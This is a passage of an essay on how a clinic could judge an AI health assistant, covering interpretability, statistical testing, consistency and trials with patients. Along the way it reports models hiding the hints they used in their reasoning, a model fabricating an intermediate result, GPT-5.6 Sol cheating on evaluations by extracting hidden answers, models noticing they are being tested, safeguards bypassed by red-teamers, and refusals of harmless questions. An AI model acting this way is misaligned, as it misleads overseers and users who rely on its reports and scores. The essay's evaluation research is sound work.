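She would need specialist judgement only when she wanted to draw a conclusion. She would have to decide whether a feature's name was right, whether the feature affected the answer or was merely active at the time, and whether a change in the output was larger than a random edit would cause. She could not tell any of this just from seeing a feature called "drug interactions" activate on her question. Her findings would also be about a Gemma model, while the clinic's assistant runs on a closed commercial one, so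 even a specialist would have to test whether the details carried over.

### The model's own account of its reasoning

Reading what a model writes about its reasoning is much easier than reading its internals. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is working written out before the final answer. Training a model to write helpful working does not guarantee that the working describes what produced the answer, so a chain of thought may not be the explanation it naturally seems to be.

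In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions hints that influence its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a mark beside one option, and what looked like leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

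Anthropic later wrote that its newer models hardly used such hints, so the test was no longer very informative. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at Redwood Research, repeated the experiment on 30 models and found that all of them still followed hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a mark beside a wrong option on 24% of eligible questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, but rarely mentioned them.

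All 30 models acknowledged hints less often when the hint was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. When a model doesn't acknowledge a correct hint, anyone using its reasoning as a check would see a correct answer with sensible working, and no sign that the model might have answered wrongly without the hint.

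The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the project could not reproduce the original results for one model, DeepSeek R1, and the scores depended heavily on which language model judged the reasoning. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result to fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the internal evidence suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator.

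Users often cannot even read the full chain of thought. In the Redwood project, all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models provided only a summary. Suppose a patient tells the assistant that her sister takes ibuprofen with warfarin and is fine, and the assistant then says that the combination is safe. A summary that mentions the sister would be worth acting on, but if it doesn't mention her, the pharmacist cannot tell whether the patient's remark had no influence, the reasoning left it out, or the summary did.

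### Whose barriers these are

If the provider gave the clinic the weights, 13 processors, and a year of an interpretability researcher's time, it would remove the clinic's own barriers of access, equipment and skill. At one to two hours per graph, the pharmacist's 200 questions would take the researcher 200 to 400 hours. If she did as well as Lindsey and colleagues, about 50 of the graphs would give satisfying insight. Each of those would explain one token of one reply, and the question from the patient on "the thinner ones" would need another graph.

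The remaining problems would affect everyone, including the provider. Nobody has a method that explains most of a large model's behaviour, a dependable way to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one, or good evidence that examining a model's internals improves predictions of how it will respond to reworded prompts. More processors and training would let more people work on these problems, but a user cannot solve them today by buying either.

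The methods are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If an inspector tells the clinic that a particular feature suppresses warnings, and shows that the warnings return when she turns the feature down, the clinic should take this seriously. But the staff learn little about what the model will tell their patients if she says only that she looked inside it and found nothing wrong.

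## What testing from outside can show

The clinic can still ask the assistant questions and read the answers without knowing anything about its weights. Suppose the pharmacist expands her list from 200 questions to 300, and every answer is good. Her colleagues can use simple arithmetic to work out how much confidence those results justify.

### What a clean test proves

Let p be the assistant's failure rate, meaning the share of patients' questions that would get an unacceptable answer. If the pharmacist's questions are a random sample of what patients ask, each has a chance of 1 − p of getting a good answer. The chance of n good answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves

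(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The clinic's doctors may have met this rule before. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications.

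For 300 clean answers, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. This means that an assistant with a failure rate above 1% would give at least one bad answer in more than 95% of such tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the pharmacist had reason to believe beforehand. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. If one of the 300 answers had been bad, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

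This table shows what larger tests would prove and cost, if patients send 50 questions a day and the pharmacist takes a minute to judge each answer:

| Clean answers | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers a year at that rate | Time to judge the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,700 | half an hour |
| 300 | 1% | about 180 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 18 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 2 | 500 hours |

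A part-time pharmacist could manage the second row, but probably not the fourth. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, her 300 questions would have a 3% chance of revealing a failure, since 1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually. The pharmacist could therefore read about an alarming answer in the newspaper every week and never see one herself, even if the newspaper and her test were both accurate about the same model.

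Professional testers also need many tests to measure high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks to measure the length of task that a model can complete 50% or 80% of the time. METR says that measuring the equivalent for 99% would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. A question that got a good answer once may still have a small chance of getting a bad one. The researchers estimate that chance, q, for each test question, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q). They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm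 of how rare a score that high is, and extend the line to predict the highest score in the larger set.

When researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide what to fix before release. The pharmacist could not easily use the method, because it requires probabilities that a chat window doesn't show. An error of a factor of ten could also mean expecting 18 bad answers a year and getting 180. Like the 3/n rule, the method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will later ask.

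### Whose questions they are

Much of what Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say about aircraft and railways in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* also applies to the clinic. They argue that a program has no single reliability, because it works better for some users than for others, so test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They also warn that a program that copes with a hard case may fail on an easier one, unlike a bridge, which will hold a car if it holds a lorry.

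The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, and the choice of model explained 10–18%. A tester who writes every question in her own style may therefore get results that reflect her phrasing more than the product.

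The pharmacist would do better to draw questions at random from the clinic's existing patient emails and phone notes, with the names removed. But people may write differently to a chatbot at eleven at night than to a nurse. A random sample would also include few messages from small groups. If one message in 20 is in Portuguese, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Having no failures in those 15 answers would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% for patients who write in Portuguese.

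### How many trials there really were

Asking the same question ten times doesn't usually amount to ten separate trials. In an example from METR, an agent running on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, attempted tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the assistant's failures depended entirely on the question, 30 questions asked ten times each would count as 30 trials, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

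In *Humanity's First Exam*, the test with families of four similar questions, Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them in just one of the four versions. The pharmacist is therefore likely to learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it.

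The models' failures also overlapped. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers, while the other three produced 11 combined. A second product's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than an independent opinion would be.

The 3/n bound also applies to each question separately, but a patient who dislikes an answer can ask again. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of getting at least one bad answer in ten attempts would be nearly 10%.

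For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the assurance that testing gives can depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. The goal is 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give that confidence for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, they give it for only ten.

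### Right once and right every time

Published accuracy scores usually come from single tries, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions right on a single try, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%. When all 16 tries at a family of questions had to succeed, Astra scored 92.4% and Opus 63.0%, so the gap grew from about 7 points to about 29. Refusals to answer harmless questions explained 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

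The scores would have fallen further if the failures had been spread evenly across questions. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time on a single try. With that chance on every try, it would answer correctly on all 16 tries about 59% of the time (0.968^16), but it did so 85.8% of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, so it was more reliable than its average suggests on most questions and much less reliable on a few.

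Which score matters depends on the use. A doctor who asks for a draft letter can reject a bad one and try again, so a high chance of success on one try is good enough. The clinic's patients ask their questions in hundreds of different ways and act on the first answer, so the clinic needs something closer to the stricter score.

### Marking the answers

The 3/n rule assumes that the pharmacist notices every bad answer. If she notices only 80% of them, 300 apparently clean answers put the upper bound at about 1.25% instead of 1%, which is a tolerable difference. But she may also miss a whole class of errors, such as those involving a drug interaction she has never heard of, and she would not find these however many questions she asked.

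The pharmacist also has to decide what counts as failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates failure rates under three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while another, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The pharmacist should decide before testing whether an accurate reply about retinoids that never asks about pregnancy is a failure, because she may be tempted to judge some replies too leniently if she decides after reading them.

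Software can mark far more answers than she can, but its mistakes matter more as the failures become rarer. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to mark answers and had a second model review those marked wrong. The second model flagged 3% of these as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all replies. An error rate this low hardly affects a comparison between scores of 92% and 63%. But in a search for failures that occur once in 10,000 replies, false alarms at 0.3% would outnumber real failures by 30 to one. The review also didn't cover the answers the first model had marked right, so it could not show how many bad answers that model had missed.

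The test questions themselves need checking. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions, and most of their human testers could solve the original versions. But a later review removed 115 of the families for faults such as ambiguous wording or incorrect reference answers.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the marker had then become more important than the number of trials. The problem is greater with language models, because a program can put 30,000 questions to an assistant overnight but the clinic still has only one pharmacist to mark the answers.

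### Starting the count again

A clean record applies only to the version she tested. She should not rely on it after the provider changes the model, which may happen without notice, or after a repair. If one of the 300 answers is bad and the software firm fixes it by adding a line to the system prompt, the new line could spoil an answer that used to be good. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

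Repairs bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, engineers removed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, they had tested the system for 22 times as long as it could then be expected to run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, they had tested it for 70 times as long. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

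### Looking for trouble

The pharmacist could instead ask about topics where she expects mistakes. In an invented example, 1% of patients' questions are about retinoids, and the assistant mishandles 5% of those, or one question in 2,000 overall. A random sample of 300 questions would have about a 14% chance of catching at least one of these mistakes, but 60 questions about retinoids would have a 95% chance.

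If 3 of those 60 went wrong, she would know the assistant had a fault and could show the firm the replies. She should not tell her colleagues that the assistant fails 5% of the time, because that rate applies only to questions about retinoids. She could estimate how often retinoid failures would affect patients by multiplying 5% by the share of questions that are about retinoids, which she could get from the clinic's old emails.

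The same calculation applies when a test finds no bad answers. If a model answered 300 retinoid questions well, the upper bound on its rate of bad answers about retinoids would be 1%. Since retinoids make up 1% of all questions, bad answers about them would occur in at most about 1 in 10,000 questions overall. A random test would need 30,000 questions to establish a bound that low, although it would cover every topic.

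When testers use more ingenious ways to search for failures, nobody knows how to convert their results into a failure rate for ordinary use. Expert testers at AISI found a way to word requests that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. This proved that a determined attacker could bypass the safeguards, but not how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also came from a search for failures, so its scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they go wrong in daily use.

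### The set-up changes the score

The tools, instructions and limits that testers choose can change a result as much as the model does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", or how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.4's time horizon seemed at first to be about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

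A month later, METR (2026) ran into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

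A model's test score also depends on how much text it is allowed to process. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests in which models tried to break into simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI's guide recommends that testers describe such a score as performance under a given limit, not as the most the model can do. A low limit can still be reasonable. In another set of tests, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens, which understated what they could do but kept their results comparable.

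A test of what a model could do for a hacker is falsely reassuring if its set-up is too weak. For the clinic, the risk is a test with a stronger set-up than its assistant uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure at its highest reasoning setting, but only 35.3% at a low setting. More reasoning usually costs more, so a small software firm might well choose a low setting. A good published score for the model would then be a poor guide to how well the assistant performs.

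OpenAI suggests using the strongest credible set-up to find out what a model can do, a shared set-up to compare models, and the strongest credible attack to test safeguards. The clinic just wants to know how this product will behave with its patients, so the pharmacist should test the firm's finished product at the reasoning setting that patients will get.

A score can also be too high because the model's training data contained the questions or close copies of them, which engineers call contamination. Kelly and colleagues guard against it by publishing only 112 of their 544 questions. The pharmacist would run the same risk if she took her questions from a textbook or an exam website. Changing the details would help, because models sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. An assistant that had learned the standard warning about ibuprofen and warfarin might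 repeat it to a patient who had asked about a different painkiller. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of wrong answers to this mistake or to accepting a false premise.

### When the model can tell who is asking

The pharmacist could ask the same questions as her patients, word for word, and still get different answers if the model has information about who is asking. In a study published in August 2026 for Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. They used 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities, ordinary people, and invented employees of AI organisations. In most of the experiments, the model received the identity through an email address and a short note in its memory, as it can in a real product.

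The average effects were small. When the user seemed to be a prominent person in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. It also graded other answers slightly lower and reasoned more often before replying. A few of these people produced much larger shifts. Invented employees of the same organisations had a smaller effect in the same direction. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, most showed similar shifts in confidence and grading. The newest GPT and Claude models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, so reading it would not have revealed the effect.

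Zhong and colleagues point out that many safety tests use made-up names and companies, and so may miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. Statistically, the user's identity is part of the prompt, so testers and patients send different prompts even when they type the same words. A larger test would give the tester a tighter bound on the failure rate for people like her, but not for patients.

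The effect is probably a minor worry for the clinic. The study mostly measured attitudes and judgements, and early trials on more clear-cut tasks tended to show no effect. But the pharmacist can easily guard against it by testing from an ordinary patient account instead of one that identifies her as staff.

Models can also detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's account of the model, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) describes an agent that worked out which organisation was running it and who the human operator was, despite precautions.

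Awareness of a test doesn't always change the result. OpenAI's guide describes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was a test of its behaviour, compared with none in a version without the threat. The high scores are evidence that the model did not hold back on purpose, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw no sign of a test.

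Good results can become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

One response is to examine real use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies and thinks that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. With patients' consent, the clinic's pharmacist could read 30 randomly chosen conversations a week. If they were all good and nothing changed for a year, the upper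 bound on the rate of bad conversations would be about 0.2%, and the questions, users and set-up would all be real. But she would read each bad answer only after a patient had received it.

### What the clinic's own tests are good for

Small tests are good at catching frequent failures. An assistant that mishandles one question in 20 has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 60 questions, which the pharmacist could mark in an hour. Many faults that would make a product plainly unsuitable are frequent ones, such as out-of-date leaflets, trouble with brand names, or a filter that refuses ordinary questions.

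She can also use her tests to choose between products, as long as she asks each one the same questions. Suppose two assistants answer the same 200 questions. Only the first fails on 12 of them, and only the second fails on 2. If the products were equally good, each of those 14 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. She has good reason to prefer the second assistant for questions like these, though she still knows only roughly how often either one fails.

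If neither assistant fails during the test, the test cannot show which is more reliable. Both could have failure rates anywhere from zero to 1.5%, so one could fail a hundred times as often as the other.

The clinic can make a small test cover more of what the assistant does by narrowing what it answers. The clinic could limit the assistant to the 20 medicines it prescribes most and ten common questions about each, and send everything else to the pharmacist in the morning. Her 200 questions would then cover every combination once, in one wording. She could spend another 100 on messages the assistant should pass to her, starting with "back is killing me, is nurofen ok, im on the thinner ones".

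## How well people predict and judge a model

Suppose the assistant passes the pharmacist's tests and the clinic starts using it. Patients then have to decide which questions to ask it and whether to believe the replies, and these decisions take different abilities. A father who suspects that chatbots are unreliable on children's doses has predicted a failure, and may ring the clinic instead. If he asks anyway and is told to give double the right dose of paracetamol, he will find it hard to recognise the error unless he already knows roughly what the dose should be. The pharmacist would spot the error at once, but she may not be able to predict which questions will produce one.

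### Habits learned from people

People have a lot of practice judging what other people know. A pharmacist who can explain a rare interaction between two cancer drugs surely knows the usual dose of paracetamol, because she learned the easy things first. Someone who talks about warfarin clearly and in detail has probably studied it, because bluffing at length is hard.

A language model's success on a hard task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed on an easier one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy too, because a model trained to produce likely text writes smoothly whether or not the content is true. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers have made this worse by training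 models in ways that usually penalise hedging. When a question was beyond them, early models often gave no usable answer, while later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer.

### Predicting success and failure

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. They trained a small language model to imitate the revisions, and compared the resulting beliefs with which questions eight models got right.

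Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's belief that it will. The score for that question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on doubting wrong answers. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and with α = 99, it suits one who relies on it only when she is at least 99% sure it is right.

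GPT-4 had the highest average of the eight models at α = 1 (0.569) and the lowest at α = 99 (0.379). It could answer more questions than the others, but its good answers led people to trust it too much. The ranking at α = 99 is uncertain, because the averages ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the researchers estimated them from 500 pairs of questions.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can perform worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She trusts the second with all her mathematics. If she asks equal numbers of each of the three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

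People's sense of difficulty is still some help in predicting where models will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and graded each question by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Models did worse on the questions people expected to be harder, but they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

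All of those models date from 2023 or earlier. Mistakes on easy questions have since become much rarer, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed, but they may not have become much easier to foresee. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. The difficulty these probes detected was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty.

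### Recognising a wrong answer

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed people models' answers and asked whether each one was correct, incorrect or an evasion. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could tell were hard. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and participants rarely accepted wrong ones. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would need to know the answer already to check the reply.

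*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The study took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to words, which participants could not see. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. Participants who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right one 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

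Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A patient may therefore find a full page about blood thinners more convincing than two sentences, although the extra length doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer chatbots, had ten laypeople and five physicians rate answers to patients' questions. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. But they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Neither pattern is certain with so few raters, but a patient who prefers the reply that is easiest to read could be choosing one that is less accurate and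 complete.

### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested prediction and recognition together in people's own conversations with language models. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions.

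The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. One group used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, another used one running on Llama 3, and a third used one running on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and for each one chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

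| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

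The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

The table suggests that things went wrong at two points. Models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

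Participants then failed to use much of what the models got right. In at least 47% of the conversations where a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average. 34.0% of these suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

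The models caused some of the failures. Two people given the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, described it to GPT-4o in similar words. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and got advice to rest in a dark room. The other, who added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, was told to go to an emergency room. A doctor who heard the first description would probably have asked how the headache began.

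The trial has limits. People who are really in pain may describe their symptoms better, or worse, than people paid £2.25 to imagine them. When the models were tested alone, they read a full description written by doctors, an advantage that no real chatbot gets. The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users will also do better.

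Newer models still have trouble judging how urgent a case is, even when no user is involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 scenarios, under 16 sets of conditions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies.

### What a test score leaves out

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

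Replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model did not work much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a modest link between these tests and real use, but the study gives no reason to rely on one.

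So a good score for the clinic's assistant, even on the pharmacist's own questions, does not predict how well the assistant and its patients will do together. A bad score is still a good reason to reject it, since patients are unlikely to make up for its mistakes. The clinic also can't assume that expert users would solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

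Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares the testing that chatbots need to clinical trials of new medicines, in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026). The clinic could run a very small version in an afternoon. Staff could give 20 volunteers a card saying that they take a tablet to prevent clots, their back hurts and there is Nurofen in the cupboard, and let them ask the assistant about it in their own words. The staff would then ask each volunteer what they would take, and mark that decision instead of the assistant's reply. If one patient in five would come away with a dangerous plan, the test would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such plan, though it could miss rarer problems. Another 20 volunteers could use the clinic's leaflets instead, so that staff could see whether the assistant is an improvement.

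### What might help

People get better at judging a model through practice only if they find out when they were wrong. A patient who takes bad advice and recovers anyway may never learn that the advice was bad. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but this does not show that the information was right.

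Teaching people a model's weak points works better, at least for prediction. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people when they would rely on GPT-3.5, taught them where it tended to fail, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures. On some topics, though, people did worse because they applied the warnings to questions they didn't fit. On moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The study had no untaught group for comparison, and most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

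An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same lessons and found that they did not make people's final answers more accurate when the model helped them. Both results could be right, because someone who knows that a model is weak on a topic may still not know the correct answer. The lessons also go out of date. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five topics worth warning people about for GPT-3.5 and only one for GPT-4o.

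Displaying the model's uncertainty has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Such a warning could help a patient more, because she can wait and ask the pharmacist, while these readers had nobody else to ask.

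The displayed uncertainty has to be accurate, though, and a model's stated confidence is often too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All of them were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed at.

The evidence on source links is more limited. People who used Command R+, the model that searched the web, did no better in the trial than the other chatbot users. This is weak evidence against links, because the models also differed in other ways. A link to the relevant paragraph of a medicine leaflet could let a patient check a reply she otherwise couldn't, provided she opens the link and the leaflet is up to date.

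Asking the same model again can reveal that its advice is inconsistent. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports an experiment in which GPT-5 gave both right and wrong advice on the same case 42% of the time. Asking several times and taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by four percentage points on average, but the researchers advise patients against this because they could miss a real emergency. Asking a different model is less redundant, but *Humanity's First Exam* found that different models often fail on the same questions. If the models disagree, the patient has to choose between them, which people in the trial did badly. It would be better for the patient to treat the disagreement as a reason to call the clinic.

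Changing the assistant may help more than training its users. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) argues that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients don't realise is relevant. OpenAI told reporters that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the model used in the trial. In a blinded comparison in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a chatbot that sought more context as more helpful than an ordinary one, though their ratings do not show that its advice was more accurate.

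*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, measured how often people correctly decided where to seek care. A good symptom-checking app raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while a language model left it about the same (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Apps of this kind usually take people through a structured series of questions, which may be why it helped. The software firm could likewise have the assistant ask which blood thinner a patient takes before it discusses Nurofen. Trying this with the clinic's 20 volunteers would show whether people can answer the question.

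## Who inspects models for others

A trial with 20 volunteers would test the clinic's assistant as patients would use it. It would not show the staff how the provider trained the model, or how easily an attacker could bypass its safeguards. Plenty of people already inspect models for others, and the clinic can read many of their findings for free, but few of them are looking for mistakes about medicines.

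### Developers and the people they hire

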